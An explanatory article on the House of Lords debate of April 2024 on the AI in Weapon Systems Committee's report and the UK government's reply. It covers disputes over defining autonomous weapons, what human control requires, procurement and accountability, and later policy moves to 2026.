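# The House of Lords debate of April 2024 on artificial intelligence in weapon systems

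## The report, the government's reply and the debate

On 19 April 2024 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, debated the use of artificial intelligence in weapons. Members discussed *Proceed with Caution*, the report that the Lords' AI in Weapon Systems Committee had published in December 2023, and the government's reply of February 2024. They disagreed about whether the UK should define autonomous weapons, what human control of such weapons requires, and whether the existing law of war is enough to govern them.

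The UK has no official definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS). In its call for evidence, which the trade publication Airforce Technology quoted, the committee described such systems as ones that can "select, detect and engage targets with little to no human intervention". That description covers weapons ranging from a ship's gun that fires by itself on incoming missiles to a drone that picks its own targets over land.

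International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to all of them. Its two most relevant rules here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause excessive harm to civilians relative to the military advantage it brings. Both rules require judgement, and much of the argument in the Lords was about whether a person still exercises that judgement when software finds or chooses the target.

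### The committee

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, first suggested the inquiry. The House agreed to the motion that created it on 31 January 2023 (Parallel Parliament, *Membership Motions*, 2023, reproduced from Hansard, the official record). The motion named thirteen members under Lord Lisvane, gave them power to call witnesses, and required them to report by 30 November. They formed a special inquiry committee, which the House creates for one subject and then dissolves. The committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that sent in one of the submissions.

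Drone Wars UK criticised the committee's membership as "drawn entirely from the core of the UK's political and military establishment". This was an overstatement, since the members included a bishop and an IT businessman, but several did have defence backgrounds. Lord Browne of Ladyton had been Defence Secretary, Lord Hamilton of Epsom a defence minister, and Lord Houghton of Richmond the head of the armed forces. Lord Lisvane had been clerk to the Commons Defence Committee for six years in the 1980s. People with such careers were unlikely to recommend giving the weapons up, but, as Drone Wars UK also recognised, their experience would make their criticisms hard for ministers to dismiss.

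During the year, Lord Mitchell, an IT businessman, joined the committee, and Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent left because her work on Labour's front bench took up her time. She later wound up the debate for the Opposition and began by apologising to the committee's chairman.

### The recommendations and the reply

Lord Lisvane opened the debate by reducing the report's 36 conclusions and recommendations to four priorities (Parallel Parliament, 2024). He wanted the government to lead international work on regulating AWS, including by seeking a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. He also wanted it to adopt an operational definition of AWS, ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life, and rebuild a procurement system that witnesses had described to the committee as bureaucratic, poorly accountable and weak on software and data.

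Despite its concerns, the committee accepted that AI could make weapons faster and more accurate and might reduce casualties. It asked for enough research funding to realise these benefits.

The government published its reply, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), on 19 February 2024, the date given on its web page *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). The reply was a command paper (CP 1023), a document that a minister formally presents to Parliament. Computer Weekly's report on the debate, *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons*, wrongly dates the reply to late March.

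The government agreed with much of the report. It committed to human control throughout a system's life and accepted that accountability cannot pass to a machine. It said operators would need proper training, perhaps with a renewable licence. The Ministry of Defence (MoD) promised to publish the minutes, membership and terms of reference of the outside panel that advises it on AI ethics, and had done so by the day of the debate.

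The refusals were fewer but concerned the recommendations that Lord Lisvane cared about most. The government would not adopt a definition of AWS. It would not back the committee's call for a swift new international instrument on lethal AWS, arguing that IHL was already sufficient. On nuclear weapons, it restated its promise of human political control but did not take up the proposed ban on AI.

Much of the government's reply neither fully accepted nor rejected the committee's recommendations. The committee wanted an independent group of experienced executives to overhaul the buying of defence AI, and the government said it would "examine options", possibly including such a group. When the committee asked for testing standards specific to AWS, the government called its existing processes robust and said it would review them. Lord Lisvane, who noticed this pattern, welcomed six points and gave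 the reply "two cheers", but complained that ministers had accepted the importance of accountability to Parliament without showing how they would provide it.

### A Friday afternoon in the Lords

A take-note debate takes its name from its motion, "That this House takes note of" a report. It lets members air their views without deciding policy, and they can agree to the motion even if they dislike the report. The House agreed to this one without a vote and adjourned at 3 pm. The result therefore doesn't show how much support the committee had, and the speeches are the only evidence of where members stood.

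Sixteen people spoke, including the minister, the Earl of Minto. Half of them had sat on the committee at some point. The table groups them by what they mainly pressed for, though the grouping is approximate in several cases. Crossbenchers belong to no party.

| Speaker | Bench | On the committee | Leaning | Main plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Lisvane | Crossbench | Chair | Go further | Action on the four priorities |
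| Lord Browne of Ladyton | Labour | Yes | Go further | A definition, even a provisional one |
| Lord Mitchell | Labour | Yes | Go further | A better reply and continuing review |
| Lord Holmes of Richmond | Conservative | No | Go further | Legislation, with public engagement |
| Lord Clement-Jones | Liberal Democrat | Yes | Go further | New international rules |
| Lord Hamilton of Epsom | Conservative | Yes | Less caution | Keeping up with enemies who adopt AI |
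| Lord Houghton of Richmond | Crossbench | Yes | Less caution | No "undue caution" |
| Lord Stevens of Birmingham | Crossbench | No | Less caution | Speed in the Royal Navy |
| Earl of Erroll | Crossbench | No | Less caution | No rules that bind only the law-abiding |
| Earl Attlee | Conservative | No | Between | Realism about what a war of survival forces |
| Bishop of Newcastle | Bishops | No | Between | Human moral responsibility |
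| Baroness Hodgson of Abinger | Conservative | Yes | Between | Weapons on the agenda of AI summits |
| Viscount Waverley | Crossbench | No | Between | Human command over lethal force |
| Lord St John of Bletso | Crossbench | No | Between | More money for defence AI |
| Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent | Labour front bench | For a time | Between | Common terms with allies |
| Earl of Minto | Conservative, minister | No | Government | The position in the reply |

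Computer Weekly reported a split in the House between peers who wanted more caution and peers who wanted less. The split did not follow party lines, and committee members were also divided. Lord Hamilton said he had worried that his colleagues would be "somewhat Luddite" and was relieved when they were not. He had signed the report but expected nothing to come of the committee's hopes for international law. Lord Houghton, speaking for himself, blamed the gloom on the expert witnesses, some of whom he called "technical doom-mongers". Earl Attlee agreed with both the report and the government, although the government had rejected some of the report's main recommendations two months earlier.

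Lord Stevens and the Earl of Erroll worried about too much caution for different reasons. Lord Stevens said that anyone who wants a bigger navy needs AI to get more out of its existing ships, for example in mine hunting or air defence against drone swarms. He thought that peacetime risk aversion was slowing trials. The Earl of Erroll, who had served fifteen years in the Territorial Army, said that many states pay lip service to IHL and use it to shackle countries that obey it. Yet he also wanted a human at the end of the decision-making process, and Lord Hamilton wanted the same for nuclear weapons. The House disagreed mostly about how fast to adopt AI and how useful new rules would be.

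Some speakers declared outside interests. Lord Houghton's were the most relevant to his argument, since he advises Thales, Tadaweb and Whitespace, which all have an interest in AI for defence. The Earl of Erroll declared that he was involved in generative AI with two ventures, Kaimai and FIDO. But Lord Holmes, who advises the technology company Boston Ltd, wanted legislation, so having commercial ties did not always mean opposing it.

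### Buying software and paying people

Hardly anyone defended the MoD's procurement. Lord Hamilton said it had been poor for years, including when he was responsible for some of it. He also described a change that makes this weakness more damaging. Industry once looked to defence budgets to pay for research that might later find civilian uses, but American technology companies now spend so much on their own research that defence has to take what it can from them.

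Lord Mitchell gave two examples of how quickly the field had moved. Nvidia, which designs the chips that much AI runs on, appeared in only one footnote of the committee's report, but by April 2024 it was the third most valuable company on the US stock market. The committee had missed Anduril, a Californian maker of attack drones whose weapons were already in use in Ukraine. He doubted that officials used to working with Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems could deal with such firms, and thought the ministry needed "translators".

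The MoD had given a partial answer seven months earlier, at a hearing whose transcript the committee published as *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023). Paul Lincoln, the ministry's Second Permanent Secretary, said that a new commercial process, Commercial X, had cut the average time to reach a contract from around 240 days to 120. The ministry had also set itself a three-year limit for software projects. James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, said the idea was to accept a system that does 70 per cent of what the forces want, put it into service and improve it there.

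These changes speed up procurement, but the committee had complained at least as much about competence. It had heard that the MoD was short of people who understand software and data. It also warned that when a supplier has trained a model elsewhere, the buyer may be unable to inspect the training data. Signing a contract in half the time does not address that. The government responded more directly when it promised to examine ways of making suppliers disclose the model, its data and how they trained it, and to write the MoD's ownership of its own data into contracts.

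People who could check such disclosures are expensive to employ. Baroness Doocey, another member, had pressed Lincoln on pay at the hearing until he gave a figure. He said a new pay framework added about 10 per cent to the salaries of data and digital staff, but the MoD might still pay half of what the private sector does, or less. He had no figures to hand on how many key staff had left. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes told the AI in Weapon Systems Committee that people stayed for the mission, though many would probably leave after five or seven years, and that the country still gained if they moved into industry.

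The committee was not persuaded and called for new pay scales or for staff on secondment from companies. In its reply, the government conceded that it could not match private pay and pointed to the sense of purpose, more flexible allowances and a new official in charge of AI talent. Lord Mitchell, who favoured secondments, was "not sure that we were heard". The government had partly taken up the idea, as it had written of more exchange with the technology sector, and the Earl of Minto spoke of careers that "zigzag" between public and private employers. Neither gave a figure for such moves, and the civil service pay grades did not change.

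Baroness Anderson told the House that a Labour government would appoint a national armaments director to lead procurement. Labour took office that July and commissioned a strategic defence review, which reported in June 2025. According to a House of Lords Library briefing (2026), the reviewers proposed contracts within three months for commercial technology and spending at least a tenth of the equipment budget on novel technologies each year. The government endorsed all 62 recommendations. Lincoln was already reporting 120 days in 2023, not much longer than three months, so the budget target may be harder to meet.

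### Spending figures and Parliament's access

The committee could not tell whether the UK was spending the right amount on military AI, because nobody published how much it spent. It asked the MoD to include the figure in its statistical bulletins every year. The government replied that AI is usually a component of something larger, and compared the task to pricing the AI inside a smartphone. It said it was looking for a better method over the medium term. Lord Stevens, who otherwise praised the report, agreed with the government on this point. He argued that AI would soon be everywhere in defence and "financially impossible to demarcate".

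Lord St John had looked for the share of the defence budget going to AI weaponry and found no figure. The Earl of Minto replied that the MoD had about 250 AI projects under way or about to start. It had tripled its spending on AI research over three years, with more than £54 million spent in the latest year and £115 million over the period. He said investment outside raw research was "probably" nearer to £400 million.

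The research figures show that the ministry can count spending that is labelled as AI. But the minister did not say what period the £400 million covered or which activities he had included, which is roughly the difficulty Lord Stevens had described. On this evidence, the ministry could still have published a yearly figure for research and an estimate for the rest, so that Parliament could compare spending from one year to the next.

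The committee had also asked for enough parliamentary time and information to examine policy on military AI, and had warned ministers not to use secrecy to avoid accountability. The government called such accountability "of paramount importance", cited the closed briefings it had given the inquiry, and promised to share "suitable information" on classified programmes, with ministers deciding what was suitable. It was less receptive to involving the wider public, writing that consultation or polling was not common practice in defence. The Bishop of Newcastle still asked for a commitment to public education, and Lord Holmes cited the Warnock commission as the example to follow because he believed its public engagement had made IVF acceptable.

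The Earl of Erroll doubted that Parliament could keep up. "We are no good at scrutinising at high speed," he said. Lord Mitchell shared the worry but wanted a formal mechanism to keep the report up to date. He called the government's reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong", and said that he had pushed hard for the mechanism and the government had "totally ignored" it. That charge is a little unfair, because the mechanism is not among the 36 conclusions and recommendations. But he also put the question directly to the minister, who did not answer it in his speech.

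Once the committee was dissolved, the Lords had no permanent body for the subject. The Commons Defence Committee later reported on defence AI but decided not to repeat the Lords' work on lethal autonomous weapons. The Lords has since returned to the subject in broader debates. On 5 June 2026 the Archbishop of Canterbury moved a take-note motion on AI's effect on "human relationships and society" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In that debate Baroness Helic, a Conservative, compared the arrival of autonomous weapons to that of nuclear arms, but said that autonomous weapons are cheap and hard to contain. She asked whether ministers supported international efforts to regulate or prohibit fully autonomous weapons (Langford, *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns*). A take-note debate on the future capability of the armed forces was due to follow on 16 July.

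In October 2026 Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, suggested something similar to Lord Mitchell's idea. He asked whether the House would try out a regular slot for questions on AI, given how fast the technology was moving. According to the answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the procedure committee had no plans for one, since members could already use urgent and topical questions, but it would consider proposals.

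## Whether the UK should define autonomous weapons

Autonomy comes in degrees, and a weapon may have it in some functions but not others. The committee therefore proposed two definitions in conclusion 5 (paragraph 54 of its report), which the UK Government reprinted in its reply. "Fully" autonomous weapon systems are those that, "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" and "without further intervention by an operator". "Partially" autonomous ones have "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions", for which the committee gave the examples of identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets. Read literally, the second definition also covers fully autonomous weapons, but the committee presumably meant it for weapons that fall short of the first.

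The Ministry of Defence (MoD) once had its own definition. Its doctrine on unmanned aircraft required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction" and to choose a course of action without human oversight. No existing machine could do that. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by the disarmament group Article 36, argued that this wording let the MoD promise never to acquire autonomous weapons without giving up anything it might want to build. According to Airforce Technology, an earlier Lords committee, on AI in general, told the government in 2018 to align its definition with the rest of the world's and warned of a "semantic haze". The MoD answered that there was no international consensus to align with. States were still discussing the question in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty.

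The ministry later withdrew that doctrine. Lord Browne understood that it now used NATO's definition of "autonomous", which describes a system that pursues desired goals within set parameters and may act unpredictably while doing so. He called this a small step forward but noted that it left "desired", "goals", "unpredictable" and, "extraordinarily, 'parameters'" undefined. The definition also covers only the adjective and doesn't specify which weapons it applies to.

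### The arguments over defining

The government first argued that IHL already prohibits the irresponsible behaviour that worried the committee, whatever weapon is involved. The Earl of Minto concluded that "defining them will not strengthen their lawful use". He may well have been right, but the committee mainly wanted a definition for making policy and taking part in international talks. Lord Holmes said that without one it was hard to form any plan or strategy, and compared the attempt to nailing gelignite to a wall. Lord Browne asked how ministers could make policy on weapons for which they could not find "even provisional words". In its written reply, the government acknowledged that people make this argument, but moved on to the politics without answering it.

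The government's political worry was that campaigners treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban. It called this a threat to UK defence interests at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine, though it did not accuse the committee of wanting such a ban. The worry has some merit. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, told the committee that anyone drafting a treaty on a category of weapons has to define the category. A government that opposes the treaty therefore has a reason to withhold the definition. In 2016 the Defence Secretary, Michael Fallon, argued that it was too soon to ban "something we simply cannot define".

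Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, repeated Fallon's words to the committee. According to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 15 June, he asked why the UK opposed a ban on weapons that it had promised never to use. In the debate, Lord Clement-Jones asked the minister, the Earl of Minto, a similar question about how new international law would threaten British defence interests. Minto said he would answer Clement-Jones's questions in writing.

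A state can also define these weapons without agreeing to ban them. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explained the ICRC's approach to the Lords committee on 23 March 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The ICRC defines autonomous weapons broadly, as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. It asks for a ban only on those whose effects people cannot predict and control and those that attack people. For the rest, it asks for limits on where and when armed forces use them, and against what targets.

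The American example gives the government even less reason to worry. The US Department of Defense has had a definition since 2012, and American diplomats have continued to argue in Geneva against stigmatising autonomy in weapons.

The MoD had also told the committee that a narrow definition "could become quickly outdated" (quoted in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, 2023). Earl Attlee was "relaxed" about the MoD's reluctance to adopt a definition because one might leave out developments that nobody had anticipated. Lord Lisvane believed that a future-proof definition was possible. Naval Technology reported him as saying that people would need to agree on how to amend it if something wholly unforeseen appeared. Lord Browne would have settled for provisional wording that showed what the government currently thought.

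American experience supports them here too. Christian Enemark quotes the 2012 US wording in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, under which an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Tom Watts quotes the January 2023 version in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, which drops only the word "human" from that phrase. The wording lasted because it describes what the weapon does rather than the technology inside it. The committee's definition of "fully" autonomous is close to the US wording. The government complained that the committee's definition covered too much, so the danger that it would be too narrow hardly applied.

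Ministers also expected hostile states to exploit a definition. The Earl of Minto said that countries which ignore international law could use one to constrain the "legitimate research of responsible nations". Lord Browne had already argued that vagueness helps such countries too. He cited Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, whose evidence appears in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 27 April. She said that states had "cynically" set almost science-fictional thresholds for autonomy, which let them develop and test these weapons without calling them autonomous. Lord Browne applied her point to "unscrupulous states", but the UK's old doctrine had also set a threshold of this kind.

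Lord Browne used Russell's evidence more loosely, citing it to show that a lack of specificity was creating ambiguity between governments. Russell had mostly been attacking the old British wording, which he said defined "the empty set", so that a ban based on it would ban nothing. The ministry had already withdrawn the doctrine that contained this wording. Lord Browne was objecting to the lack of a definition rather than to a bad one, although other governments have to guess what the UK means in either case. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared the official definitions of states and international bodies and found that they focus on different aspects of the weapons, which they thought harmed understanding.

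Russell told the committee that the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone, was originally advertised as capable of autonomous hits on human targets, and that Turkey's ambassador later denied in Geneva that anyone had ever claimed this. A shared definition would make such denials harder. But it would not settle whether anyone had used the drone in its autonomous setting, which Alexander Blanchard of the Alan Turing Institute, another witness, said was unclear.

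Lord Stevens raised a different objection, that Parliament would be making "a category mistake" if it tried to regulate AI as a discrete category of weapon, because AI is a spectrum of general-purpose technologies. That is a good reason not to legislate for "AI weapons", but it has less force against the committee's definitions, which don't mention AI. A fairly crude machine could meet them, and Hinds accepted that even a mine would fit the ICRC's definition.

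Lubell made nearly the opposite complaint, that definitions based on autonomy leave out the role of AI. At the same hearing, Daragh Murray, a lawyer at Queen Mary University of London, gave the example of software picking out a target from intelligence data and a normal fighter jet then attacking it. The software has made an important decision, but most definitions would not count the jet as an autonomous weapon. The committee's "partially" autonomous class might cover this case, because it includes identification, but only if the software counts as part of the weapon system.

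Lubell preferred to clarify the rules for all weapons, however anyone defines them. Even Article 36, which criticised the old wording, thought in 2018 that the UK should work out what human control it wanted to keep before replacing that wording. The Earl of Minto similarly said that the key safeguard was human involvement and not "a definition or document". This is the most persuasive case for waiting, but it only works if the government is more specific about control than it has been about autonomy.

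Baroness Anderson, for Labour, appreciated the government's concern about a narrow definition, but thought that having none must make conversations with allies and industry harder. The American data company Palantir, which works for armed forces, had told the committee that a common definition would help and had recommended the American one. Baroness Anderson asked whether the minister would consider "an agreed framework" as an alternative. She did not describe what it would contain, and he did not respond to the idea.

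The MoD's 2022 AI strategy already contained a possible basis for such a framework. It set out a five-step scale from human-operated systems to "highly autonomous" ones, which make independent decisions within goals set by people. Allies could agree on a scale like this without deciding whether to ban any of the systems on it. However, the scale has no step for "fully autonomous", the term the minister relied on.

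### Does the UK have fully autonomous weapons?

The Earl of Minto told the House that the UK does not possess fully autonomous weapons systems and has "no intention of developing them". In an earlier written answer, the Ministry of Defence called this position "clear and unchanged" but also explained what it would do when "deploying autonomous weapon systems". The promise therefore depends on the word "fully". According to the debate transcript on Parallel Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones argued that the lack of a definition allowed ministers to make that promise.

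Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at short range, is the hardest case for the minister. Lord Hamilton said most major Royal Navy ships carry it, and he would be surprised if crews in the Red Sea were not using it as an autonomous weapon against Houthi missiles. According to Watts, Phalanx in automatic mode can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. In that mode, it seems to meet the committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon.

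The only doubt is whether Phalanx uses "lethal force", since shooting down a missile need not kill anyone. But the gun can kill, and Lord Hamilton had reminded a witness that an attacking aircraft would have a human being in it. If Phalanx counts, then under the committee's definition the UK already has a fully autonomous weapon and the minister's statement is false. The ministry avoided this problem in its old doctrine by calling Phalanx "automated".

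Lord Hamilton told the House that campaigners from Stop Killer Robots had said their objections did not apply to Phalanx. The witness, Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, had been less clear. She first said that missile defences were already in use and operated under IHL. When Lord Lisvane suggested that she would ban the system, she answered, "If it is targeting humans, yes." Her objection depended on the target, and the ICRC takes a similar approach. Hinds said that the ICRC's definition deliberately includes the air defences on warships. Under that approach, the government could call Phalanx autonomous and still keep it to shoot down missiles.

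A drone whose operator approves every strike does not pose this problem for the minister. Watts described the Switchblade 300, an American weapon that the UK had ordered. It weighs about 2.5 kilograms, fits in a soldier's backpack and flies up to about 10 kilometres before crashing into its target. Its software can recognise objects and follow a moving target, but according to its manufacturer, AeroVironment, the operator must approve the strike and can call it off, for example if a civilian appears. It is therefore at most partially autonomous under the committee's definitions. However, Watts warned that outsiders generally cannot verify what the operator of such a weapon does. AeroVironment officials had also claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

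The government objected to the committee's definition because it depends on what a system "can" do. It argued that campaigners might use this wording to ban weapons that never behave autonomously in practice, because of their "underlying system potential". An example would be a drone with an autonomous mode that the armed forces have locked off. This was the government's best point about the drafting, and none of the peers who wanted a definition answered it in the debate.

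How serious the problem is depends on how securely the drone's AI mode is locked. Enemark argued that human control over a weapon means less if someone can hand a critical function to AI by flicking a switch. It would be reasonable to call a drone with such a switch autonomous even when its AI mode is off.

Russell had suggested something much stronger, a physical gap between the onboard computer and the circuits that fire the weapon. He was concerned that treaty inspectors might approve a factory's human-piloted drones and someone might then reprogramme them all. With the gap, changing the software would not be nearly enough to make a drone autonomous, so it could not sensibly count as fully autonomous. The committee could have covered both designs by adding a line about who can remove the lock and how easily. The government's objection is a reason to amend the definition, but it doesn't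 show that the UK is better off without one.

### The government's own wording

In 2024, the UK government told the UN what it meant by "fully autonomous" weapons. Its *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* described weapons that lack "context appropriate human involvement" or that work "outside of human responsibility and accountability", and said that no state should develop or deploy them. This is close to the definition that the government had refused to give the Lords, but it depends on how people control a weapon rather than on what the weapon can do. It would not cover a drone with its autonomous mode locked off. It would also not cover Phalanx if the crew's decisions about when to use automatic mode count as appropriate involvement.

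The minister's statement is true on this meaning, but it would be hard to make false. The government also told the UN that nobody can remove human responsibility for using a weapon, however autonomous it is. If so, no weapon could ever operate "outside of human responsibility", and that half of the description fits nothing. Russell made the same complaint about the old doctrine. The other half depends on how much human involvement is appropriate, which the UK judges case by case. In effect, the UK has promised not to have weapons that it considers badly supervised. That promise has some value, but it does not rule out a weapon that finds and attacks people by itself if ministers think the earlier human decisions were enough.

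Labour does not appear to have adopted either a definition or Baroness Anderson's framework since taking office. In Hansard's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the Labour backbencher Markus Campbell-Savours asked whether the regulations on using these weapons were adequate. Luke Pollard, then the armed forces minister, replied on 30 June 2025 that the UK would use networks of "crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems". When Campbell-Savours asked about preventing harm, Pollard said that the UK was taking part in UN talks on "lethal autonomy" and would comply with IHL, an answer his Conservative predecessors could also have given.

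The Ministry of Defence did write a working description on 20 February 2026 for its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), which asked companies and others for evidence by 13 March. For the review, the ministry treated any equipment that senses, decides and acts with "some degree of independent decision making" as an autonomous system. The trade association techUK told its members in its *Call for evidence* (2026) that this was how the ministry "defines" such systems.

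The description is very broad because it does not mention targets or force. It would cover Phalanx and also an unarmed drone that hunts for mines, so it does not specify which weapons the UK counts as autonomous. But it supports Lord Browne's argument that provisional wording is possible, since the ministry produced some as soon as it had a practical use for it.

The Ministry of Defence's review covers safety and operational rules, from development and testing through to deployment, and the ministry wants the rules to be "as permissive and simple as possible". Four of the review's six questions are about burdens on companies, barriers to testing or ways of moving faster. On 8 July 2026 Pollard, by then the minister for defence readiness and industry, still described the work as a way "to ease the burden on industry", in a written answer that the UK Defence Journal reported. The ministry also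 expected a bill then before Parliament to help with testing by creating regulatory sandboxes, which let developers try out new technology under relaxed rules.

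## What human control of a weapon requires

Ministers refused to define autonomous weapons but promised that people would always control them. Speakers used several phrases for control that mean different things, so the promise is easy to misread.

Meaningful human control is a standard that requires enough human judgement over a weapon's use for a person to direct it and answer for its effects. The MoD intends to meet that standard through what it calls "context-appropriate human involvement", where the kind and timing of the involvement vary with the weapon and setting. Approval of each strike is much more specific, requiring a person to look at each target and accept or reject it before the weapon attacks. The minister did not promise such approval, though his words could be taken to mean it.

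### From involvement to control

According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, the Earl of Minto said that the MoD "will always have context-appropriate human involvement and, therefore, meaningful human control". The UK Government had also inferred control from involvement in its written reply, and had then inferred accountability from control.

Whether human involvement leads to control depends on what "appropriate" involvement means. If it means "enough for meaningful control", the minister's statement is true by definition, but someone still has to decide how much is enough. The reply suggests a looser meaning, since it said the MoD would tailor human involvement to "military, safety, legal and ethical objectives", taking account of the weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the threat and the risks in how the system behaves. Military objectives may favour less human involvement than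 ethical ones do, so an amount that suits the mission could be too little for meaningful control.

The government called the requirement of lawful and ethical effect "immutable", so it was not proposing to relax the law to gain speed. But that commitment is about results, and a weapon can hit only lawful targets on a given day without anyone having controlled it.

The committee had called context-appropriate control hard to define and listed factors to weigh in setting a minimum, including how complex and transparent the system is, how well the operator is trained, and where and for how long the weapon is deployed. It wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, especially when the weapon selects and attacks targets. The government agreed that there should be control at every stage but set no minimum for selection and attack.

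The government described layers of control. Before use, these are policies, risk management, testing and operator training. During use, people follow targeting procedures, set the system's parameters, monitor its performance and manage the battlespace around it. Afterwards, they report, investigate and update the system. In this account, human involvement includes any point where a qualified person uses judgement to influence or limit what the system does. The government noted that some of these people work far from the unit that deploys it.

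This is a fair description of how armed forces control most weapons. A gunner cannot call back a shell, so his control consists of what he knew and decided before he fired. However, the gunner has chosen where the shell should land, while an autonomous weapon may pick a target that nobody had in mind. The decisions made before launch therefore matter more, and an investigation afterwards can help only the people at risk from later attacks.

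To illustrate what it meant by context, the government said that an engagement at sea, or a fast air-defence system, might justify more autonomy than "a complex urban environment" would. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, and there are few civilians on the open sea for the system to mistake for one. In a city, civilians and fighters share the same streets, and telling them apart often depends on what they are doing.

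These two considerations can conflict, though. A system defending a city against drones has very little time to act and many civilians underneath it. The contrast does not settle this case, which was hardly unusual by April 2024, when Israel had just fought off a large Iranian drone and missile attack.

### Training the operator

The committee wanted operators to understand a system well enough to have the "confidence and capacity" to override it. It also wanted their training to cover the law and their own agency. The government agreed but reasonably added that an operator doesn't need to know as much as a software engineer. How much technical knowledge is enough would depend on the system.

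The MoD had already said in its 2022 AI strategy that it would explore a distinct skill set or trade for the "AI-enabled military operator", with auditable licensing and regular recertification "where appropriate". Lord Lisvane counted this among the six points he welcomed. However, the MoD had committed only to exploring the idea, and it would decide which operators needed a licence.

Training matters because people tend to trust a computer's recommendations too much, particularly when the computer is usually right. A licensed operator who knows where a system fails can better resist this tendency. But that knowledge is of little use unless the operator also has time to apply it and another source of information to check the recommendation against, which a licence cannot guarantee.

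### Why keep a person in the decision?

Nearly everyone agreed that accountability cannot pass to a machine, and the committee called human decision-making central to accountability. The government said it assigns accountability through the chain of command, rules of engagement and its system of duty holders, who are named people responsible for safety.

Baroness Anderson asked what new processes would ensure human accountability if some weapons became fully autonomous, "as seems increasingly likely". The Earl of Minto said the MoD would publish governance, accountability and reporting mechanisms that year. Viscount Waverley asked who would be liable for misuse when the rules required human oversight, and how anyone could hold to account a development team on the other side of the world. He called his questions conjectural, and the minister did not address them.

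Naming a responsible officer in advance ensures that someone will face any inquiry, but it doesn't show that the officer could have foreseen or prevented what the weapon did. The government treats human control as the basis for accountability, so it cannot use the existence of an accountable person as evidence of control.

The Bishop of Newcastle argued from the just-war tradition, in which politicians must have just cause to go to war and soldiers must fight it by just means. Just means require proportionality and discrimination, the moral counterparts of IHL's two rules. She feared that commanders would shift the moral burden of their decisions on to a system with "no moral capacity and too much opacity". She said that digital systems fit most easily with a utilitarian calculus, which adds up harms and benefits, and that the military idea of what is just sometimes departs from that calculus.

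She wanted armed forces to spell out their values and build them into a weapon's development and its command and control, but she did not conclude that a person must approve every strike. She thought that weapons designed this way might reduce or even eliminate collateral damage. But she worried that the people using them would undergo a "cultural rewiring" that would wear away their sense of responsibility, which could happen even if the weapons worked perfectly.

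To illustrate the difficulty about values, the Earl of Erroll asked how someone who programmes a drone to recognise a person's face and kill them would specify how much collateral damage to allow. He thought commanders too readily accepted a few other deaths when the target was important, and added that in an insurgency such deaths strengthen the resolve of the insurgents and their families. A programmer could set a numerical limit, but the right limit depends on who the target is and what else is happening, which is why the law leaves proportionality to a commander's judgement.

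### Earl Attlee's two drones

Earl Attlee's first example is the most concrete argument for human judgement in the debate. In it, an officer controls a drone's final decision to attack. According to his intelligence summary, the enemy's forces are losing cohesion. The drone then finds an armoured battalion group with its vehicles parked tightly in a square, in the open and without camouflage, while the crews sit around campfires a few hundred metres away. Attlee said a competent officer would see that the unit had capitulated and should not be attacked, but a drone with AI might not see this.

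The example works because the drone's picture alone does not establish whether the soldiers have stopped fighting. Soldiers at rest are normally lawful targets, so the officer has to infer that these have stopped from how the vehicles are parked, the fires and the intelligence summary. More capable software could draw the same inference if someone gave it the summary, and Attlee said only that a drone "might not" recognise the situation. But a drone instructed to find armoured vehicles would identify these as a match.

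His second example came from Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators. Attlee said a country fighting for survival may have a drone that can identify, select and attack a target by itself. If the enemy has made its other drones useless and no treaty forbids using this one, he said, the country "would have to use that fully autonomous capability" or risk losing the war or suffering heavy casualties. He thought this would be almost impossible to prevent, and that a suitable treaty would be hard to negotiate.

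Lord Clement-Jones said that Attlee had "in a sense argued against himself". Attlee's examples conflict if the jammed drone in the second reaches the battalion in the first, because the officer who would have spared the soldiers can no longer see them or stop the attack.

Attlee's two examples are compatible, because he offered the first as a reason not to go "willingly" towards full autonomy and the second as a prediction of what war would force on people. Together they imply that the states under most pressure will use these weapons knowing that some attacks will be ones a human would have refused. Necessity explains why those states would use the weapons, but it doesn't make the attacks any less wrong.

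Limits set before launch would reduce the problem. An officer could restrict the drone to a small area for a short time, for instance a road on which enemy armour is advancing. He could also restrict it to vehicles, which in Attlee's example would probably spare most of the men, since they are sitting some distance away. These limits would count as human involvement on the government's account, but its formula leaves it to be decided in each case whether they would be appropriate involvement for a jammed drone.

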